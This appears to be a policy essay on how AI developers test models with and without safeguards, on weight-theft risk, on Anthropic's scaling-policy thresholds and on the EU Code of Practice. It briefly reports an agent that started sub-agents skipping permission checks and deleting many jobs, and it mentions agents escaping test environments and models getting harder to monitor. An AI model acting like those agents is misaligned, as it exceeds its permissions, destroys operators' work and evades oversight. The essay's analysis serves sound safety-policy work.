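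One incident partly supports his doubts. As ai.rud.is recounts, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone, not because a monitor raised an alarm. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. Nothing suggests that the agent tried to copy itself, but a model that did try under those conditions would also have gone unobserved, at least until it caused visible damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented agents from skipping the checks.

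### Is it worth testing for an unlikely theft?

The main objection to full removal is that theft may be very unlikely. As far as anyone knows, most models have never leaked, so a developer that tests each one as if a criminal already had it seems to overstate the risk.

But the developer needs the stripped model's score to decide how much to spend on preventing theft, and the likelihood enters that decision separately:

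expected harm from theft = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance of a serious attempt to steal a model's weights during its lifetime, and that an attempt would succeed 40 percent of the time. Better security would cut the chance of success to 10 percent. Tests of the stripped and retrained model suggest that a theft would do $50 billion of harm, while tests of the production system suggest only $1 billion.

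| Version used to estimate the harm | Expected harm now | With better security | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped and retrained | $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Production system | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |

If the better security costs $200 million, it is worth more than seven times its price based on the figures in the first row, but looks like a waste of money based on those in the second. The second row is wrong because its harm estimate assumes the thief will leave the safeguards on. A developer that chose the weaker version because theft was unlikely would also have counted the low probability twice, once in the harm estimate and again when multiplying that estimate by the probability of theft.

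RAND's work on security has the same structure. RAND calls its framework for protecting algorithmic insights "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the protection someone would probably need against a given attacker but leaves open whether to adopt it.

The three factors aren't independent, however. A more dangerous model is more attractive to steal. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal models to grow as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, because theft then becomes easier by comparison. In the example, if stricter filters on the public service doubled the chance of a serious attempt to 20 percent, the expected harm from theft at the present level of security would rise to $4 billion. A developer that improves its filters may therefore need to improve its weight security too.

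### The finding on Mythos 5

The Mythos 5 system card describes the same three factors in words. Anthropic says the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. It thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to those capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. But it does not believe such states are currently prioritising this. Overall, it judges the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

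That judgement depends heavily on the states' priorities, which can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic also says that the risk of such access is no higher than for other models on the market. This is somewhat reassuring about Mythos 5, but much less so about the world as a whole if all those models would help.

The evidence on capability comes mostly from people working with the model. In one exercise, three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, all with doctorates, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs is a small sample, and no control group tested the graders' estimate.

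In the chemical trials, the model made arithmetic errors, produced over-optimistic plans, and struggled to propose anything beyond the published literature. Anthropic concluded that the model does not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, and so falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic ran the crop-protection exercise on the final Mythos 5 because refusals were unlikely to affect the results. For the expert red-teaming and the trials that measured help with weapons, it used a helpful-only snapshot from earlier in training. Anthropic expects the snapshot to be about as capable as the final model in the relevant ways but did not compare them directly, and the snapshot sometimes considered refusing or holding back. None of the biological tests Anthropic lists used a model with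 extra training on weapons material, so they better represent an insider who can query the model than a state that steals it and trains it further on its own data.

Anthropic responded to the finding by adding biology classifiers to Fable 5 and keeping its existing security controls. The classifiers help against misuse by customers, but they would do nothing against the state attacker the company describes. Anthropic says it is still actively developing its protections against that threat.

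### Tying security to capability

Frameworks for managing these risks make stronger security depend on the results of capability tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, rested on what it calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights. In its 2025 report on the protections it calls ASL-3, Anthropic likewise describes using capability thresholds to decide when to upgrade a model's safeguards.

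This works only if the developer measures capability without safeguards. In the earlier invented example, the production system scores 35 because of its refusals. That would fall below a trigger of 60, so the developer would give the weights only ordinary security, even though a thief could remove the refusals and train the model to score 70.

Anthropic has since loosened the link between capability levels and required protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as defining capability levels and the safety and security measures each would require. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026 lists, in its recommendations for the whole industry, capability thresholds that would call for heightened protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company that only has to convince itself of its safety case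 can always do so if the release matters enough to it.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the model's score. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover models that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. By Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 seems to meet the old wording but not the new one. There may be good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But when a threshold determines how well a model must be protected, rewording it can lower that requirement even though a thief would get the same model. According to ai.rud.is, the policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so even a large rise in what a stolen model could do to computer networks wouldn't formally trigger anything.

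Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after its own. Some of their practices fit the same logic. Google DeepMind recommends testing without safeguards to get an upper bound, and OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of Astra and encrypted its checkpoints. This doesn't show that test results determine either company's level of security.

### The exemption for weaker models

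The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is a marginal-risk argument, which holds that someone who can get a better model for free gains little by stealing a worse one, so elaborate protection would be wasted.

The argument is sound if "inferior" refers to what a thief could make of the model. But a developer could instead compare the two models as released, which would repeat the mistake of judging open weights by their refusals. Suppose its closed model scores 20 on a biology test because it refuses most of the questions, while an open model scores 50. With refusals removed and the same training applied to both, the closed model might score 65 and the open one 55. Comparing the released versions would exempt the closed model even though it gives thieves a real advantage. Under the Code, such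 comparisons refer to a single version of each model, but the exemption doesn't specify which one.

It also doesn't specify a field. A closed model could be worse than an open rival at mathematics and coding but better at designing proteins, and an average over many tests would hide this. The safest reading is that the closed model must be worse at every capability relevant to a serious risk, after equal efforts to remove both models' safeguards and train them further.

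Even on that reading, the exemption removes more than the duty to prevent theft, because the same commitment contains the Code's measures against insiders, including background checks and checks for tampering with training data. An employee who sabotages a widely used model could do a lot of damage even if a better model is free to download, because the harm would come from people's reliance on the sabotaged one.

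## Which versions outside testers should be given

While a model's weights are private, an outside tester can remove only as many safeguards as the developer allows. How many the developer should allow depends partly on what the tests have to prove, and people disagree about that.

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report test results for the model both with and without safeguards, because the results inform decisions besides whether to release the model. Refusal rates on a harmless model help to show whether the same safeguards would work on a later, more dangerous one. And a developer whose guarded model refuses every dangerous request in testing still has to plan for somebody getting past the refusals. Bowen and colleagues therefore reject the view that testers need only one version. On that view, safety tests serve to support a safety case, which needs only one good argument: either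 the model lacks dangerous capabilities even without safeguards (an "inability" argument), or the guarded model reliably refuses dangerous requests.

This reply works best against a developer that relies on refusals, which a better jailbreak or theft of the weights could make useless. It is weaker against a developer with a convincing inability argument. In that case, measuring refusals would mostly help with the next model, though it would also guard somewhat against the possibility that testers had failed to bring out everything the current model could do.

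Lawmakers have differed on whether to ask explicitly for tests both with and without safeguards. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required a reasonable safety case but didn't explicitly ask for both tests. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

### Four combinations of results

A developer that tests both versions can get four combinations of results. The table shows what Bowen and colleagues conclude from each. They don't discuss fine-tuning services for the cases in the first two rows, so those two entries are inferences from their more general advice.

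| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Guarded service | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses reliably | Likely safe | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards | May be safe | May be safe |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe with restrictions | Only with highly reliable safeguards | Unsafe |
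| Dangerous | Often complies | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe |

The third row shows most clearly why both results matter, because the same model could be acceptable to offer as a service but not as a download. A developer in this position should also spend more on protecting the model's weights from theft.

The first two rows of the open-weights column understate the risk, because a helpful-only model can be harmless until somebody trains it on dangerous material. In the earlier invented example, a developer following the table could release the weights based on the helpful-only score of 55, although capability fine-tuning raises the score to 70. Two test results are enough for a guarded service, but a developer that publishes weights or sells fine-tuning needs a third, from a model that testers have trained on dangerous material.

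### The 2025 illustration and its limits

Bowen and colleagues applied their scheme to four models from 2024. GPT-4o and o1 both scored at least 70 percent on hazardous chemistry but complied with dangerous requests at very different rates. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55 percent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45 percent. Both complied 10 to 15 percent of the time, as did o1.

The conclusions depend on how high a chemistry score is acceptable. With a limit of 60 percent, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom row of the table, o1 in the third, and Claude and Gemini in the first. Bowen and colleagues say Claude and Gemini might then be safe even as open-weight models. With a limit of 80 percent, all four would be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would mainly be a concern for its successors.

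The set had only 39 dangerous requests, so 10 to 15 percent is about four to six of them. For a model that complied with five, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 27 percent. This sample is large enough to separate GPT-4o from the other three models but not to rank those three. The researchers also sent the requests without jailbreaks, so a low rate is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

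More seriously, the capability scores came from guarded models, so they are only lower bounds. A model with a lower bound above 60 percent is over the limit, but a lower bound of 55 percent doesn't show that a model is under it. The suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be safe to publish therefore doesn't follow from the test. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Their survey of developers' reports is less outdated, because vague labels are still a problem for anyone given a model to test. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best they reviewed and gave detailed results for versions with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, although customers could fine-tune two versions of it with no restrictions on the training data. Meta described its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that left unclear whether the tested model still had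 its safeguards.

Labels such as Anthropic's "low-refusal" and Meta's "without guardrails" are only a little better. A model that refuses 2 percent of requests and one that refuses 25 percent could both be called low-refusal, but their scores wouldn't be comparable. A developer that supplies such a version should state how often it refuses requests.

Reporting was still uneven in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic reported using helpful-only variants in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI reported using them for GPT-5 "where relevant", without specifying which tests. Google DeepMind described its tools, prompts and repeated attempts, but the comparison lists no helpful-only version. The institute found no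 mention of such methods from the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). These disclosures concern the developers' own tests, and outside testers may have received less.

### Do three levels of access fit every threat?

Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for access in January 2026. It classifies access mainly by how much of the model's inner workings a tester can see or change:

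- Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data.
- White-box access opens up all the model's internal signals and lets testers change the objective it trains towards.

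Helpful-only models and switched-off filters both count as black-box access, since the tester still sees only text. The term reasonably describes what testers can see, but it covers very different tests. In the invented example, a tester with black-box access could get 5 from the production system by asking directly or 55 from the helpful-only model. A report that mentions only "black-box access" leaves out which version was tested, the fact that matters most for an upper bound.

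Charnock and colleagues partly solve this by combining the types of access into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access that explicitly includes helpful-only variants and the ability to turn filters on and off. AL2 adds fine-tuning without screening of the training data, and more details about the developer's own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more time.

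They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when a release decision depends on the results. These criteria leave out who can get hold of the model. If a developer publishes the weights of a slightly improved model, the small jump suggests AL1, but AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads the model can do.

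The paper makes this point only in its footnotes. One says that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when users can modify the model. Another cites a recommendation from the AI Evaluator Forum that testers should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. This is the matching rule, and it would be more useful as part of the levels.

The table starts from the threat instead and gives the lowest level that includes the necessary access.

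| Threat | What the outside tester needs | Lowest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who jailbreaks a guarded service | The production system, and a helpful-only version | AL1 |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The same, plus fine-tuning without screening | AL2 |
| Somebody who downloads or steals the weights | Fine-tuning for harm, by any method the attacker could use | AL2 for ordinary fine-tuning, AL3 for unusual methods |
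| The model's own misconduct | The version the developer will deploy, with filters on and off | AL1 |

So three general levels can express a match to a threat reasonably well if the developer also names the threat. For example, the developer could write "AL2, to assess theft by a criminal group", because "AL2" alone could also mean that the model is much better than the last one or that customers can retrain it.

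### What the EU's Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes access in general terms, as "adequate", but is more specific about versions. For assessing systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most advanced models), it defines "model" to include every version that contributes to the risk. That covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with "limited or no" safeguards, and versions in wide use. If a developer had a helpful-only copy, assessing only its public product would not satisfy this definition.

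Appendix 3.2 then requires developers' elicitation to at least match what relevant misuse actors could get out of the model, and it names fine-tuning as one way to do this. This is close to the matching rule, since each test has to fit a particular scenario and the people in it. Developers must also match the tools and software that the model is likely to have in ordinary use.

The Code draws on both sides of the dispute over one argument or two. Developers must report how the risks with safeguards in place compare with the risks "with the model fully elicited". But Appendix 3.3 lets them test the safeguards less thoroughly when the release decision relies less on those safeguards. A developer with a strong inability argument could therefore run a fairly light test of refusals.

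Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, teams that evaluate a model should have, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent outside evaluators. The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests and providing enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a score.

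The words "if it exists" leave a gap, because a developer that never makes a helpful-only version has none to hand over. Bowen and colleagues say that a developer without a suitable version should make one for the evaluation. The Code may lead to the same result indirectly. If a likely attacker could train the refusals away, a developer required to match that attacker would have to do the same.

The access list in Appendix 3.4 doesn't mention fine-tuning by outsiders either. It includes the model's internal signals and the gradients used in training, but a tester who wants to retrain the model would have to rely on the general standard in Appendix 3.2. Fine-tuning is the most important kind of access for an open-weight release, so an explicit rule would be better.

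A developer can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed, or if the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The similarity test compares scores on quick benchmarks, so it has the same weakness as the security exemption for weaker models. Two models that both refuse may get similar scores even if one is riskier. The Code also requires that nothing else suggests a material increase in risk, and that condition could still catch the difference.

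After a model is on the market, developers should also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exemption applies.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have all released open-weight models, are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the AI Act if it applies to them, but they can do so in other ways.

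### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions were about independent outside evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. Bowen and colleagues note that this power includes access to the model through an API and even to its source code.

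In early November the AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies. It had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She wanted to know how many there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents took place in Europe. Those answers could help regulators assess the models' own conduct, but they wouldn't settle which versions testers should receive for a misuse test.

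The AI Office has also been working out who should count as an outside tester. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and in October it published a report on the discussion (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). An independent expert who tests the wrong version can still produce a misleading result, so regulators will need to ask about access as well as qualifications. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

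### What testers actually received

The public record of which versions testers receive is incomplete, but it shows some improvement since Bowen and colleagues found that outsiders mostly tested models with their safeguards in place. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Outside tester | What the tester had | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2024 | METR | Versions with safeguards | Ordinary user |
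| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | SecureBio | A version OpenAI had retrained for harm | Somebody who downloads the weights |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | SecureBio | Filters off, refusals intact | Contractor whose access bypasses the filters |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | The model while it was still only a hosted service | User of that service |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | Helpful-only checkpoints and guarded configurations | Customer who jailbreaks the service |
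| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI | A pre-release version with cyber classifiers off | The model's own conduct |

SecureBio's access to Astra is the best match for a guarded service. A team with both the stripped and guarded versions can run the same questions on each and see how much the safeguards reduce the score. If two organisations test one version each, differences in their questions or prompts could account for part of the gap in scores.

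The best open-weight example is still gpt-oss, and even there OpenAI did the retraining. SecureBio could measure how dangerous that particular version was, but not whether another team could have made it more dangerous. Independent fine-tuning would test this, and it has some precedent. Charnock and colleagues report that developers have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, but they found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model.

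Testers may also get too little time with the right version. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. That may be enough time to run existing tests on a helpful-only model, but not to do serious fine-tuning.

Turning the safeguards off has also become more complicated. OpenAI now combines trained refusals with classifiers and with offline detection, which looks for misuse separately from the live conversation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal signals. Retraining a model to be helpful-only changes those signals, so these classifiers may work differently on that version, and testers should assess them on the model they will protect. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour in all external use that involves tools. Testers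 should therefore get a list of the active layers, because "safeguards off" could otherwise mean that the filters are off while a monitor is still running.

Access to a model's written reasoning belongs in AL1, but that reasoning may be becoming less informative too. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If this means misbehaviour is harder to spot in the reasoning, testers will need to rely more on what the model does.

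### What extra versions cost

Every additional version creates some risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could still lose a fine-tuning dataset or a list of weaknesses in a classifier, which would help attackers. Deeper access also puts trade secrets at risk. For example, testers may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

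Making a helpful-only model also creates risks. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that developers may weaken their security if they build one outside their usual training process. The new copy also gives thieves a more convenient target. These risks matter for a developer that would otherwise have no such model. Developers that already use helpful-only models in their own tests have accepted most of the risk, and letting a few outsiders query the same copy adds much less.

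Developers don't have to send testers the weights. Testers can query and even fine-tune a model through an interface while it stays on the developer's servers. The developer can log what they do, limit each account to what the test needs, and set it to expire automatically. For the most sensitive work, testers can come to the developer's offices. A tester could still remember a dangerous answer, but stealing the model would be much harder. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors meant that roughly 50,000 people could use its models without biological classifiers for a year. Giving access to a dozen vetted evaluators and logging their every request would be a much smaller exposure, although their versions might lack refusals as well as classifiers.

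Staff time is harder to reduce. Engineers have to set up the access, answer questions and fix faults, often just before a release. Four weeks of testing can delay the release. If the developer instead keeps training the model during the tests, the testers' version may no longer match the product. As a compromise, testers could run the long tests on an earlier checkpoint and repeat a small selection on the final model. If the scores rose noticeably, the developer would need to extend the testing.

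Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is already feasible for frontier developers and that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. One of their reasons is that companies often pay for outside assessments voluntarily. This is weak evidence about deeper access because those companies could choose what to share. The case for fine-tuning access is stronger when attackers will have it anyway. If a developer is about to publish the weights, giving testers the same files a month earlier exposes very little that won't soon be public.

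For a closed model, the developer can give different versions to different numbers of people. The Code allows this for testing after release, when the number of evaluators and the security rules may vary with the version. Many researchers could test the public product, a smaller group could use the helpful-only model, and one or two teams could fine-tune the model under close supervision. The fine-tuning group should include someone independent of the developer, because its results matter most for assessing the threat from theft and are the hardest for others to check.

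Secrecy about the results also has drawbacks. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of the gpt-oss review. For evaluations after release, the Code generally limits delays in publication to 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give governments the full results in confidence and tell the public at least whether a model crossed each threshold. The public statement should also name the version tested, since a model might score "below the threshold" only because it refused to answer.
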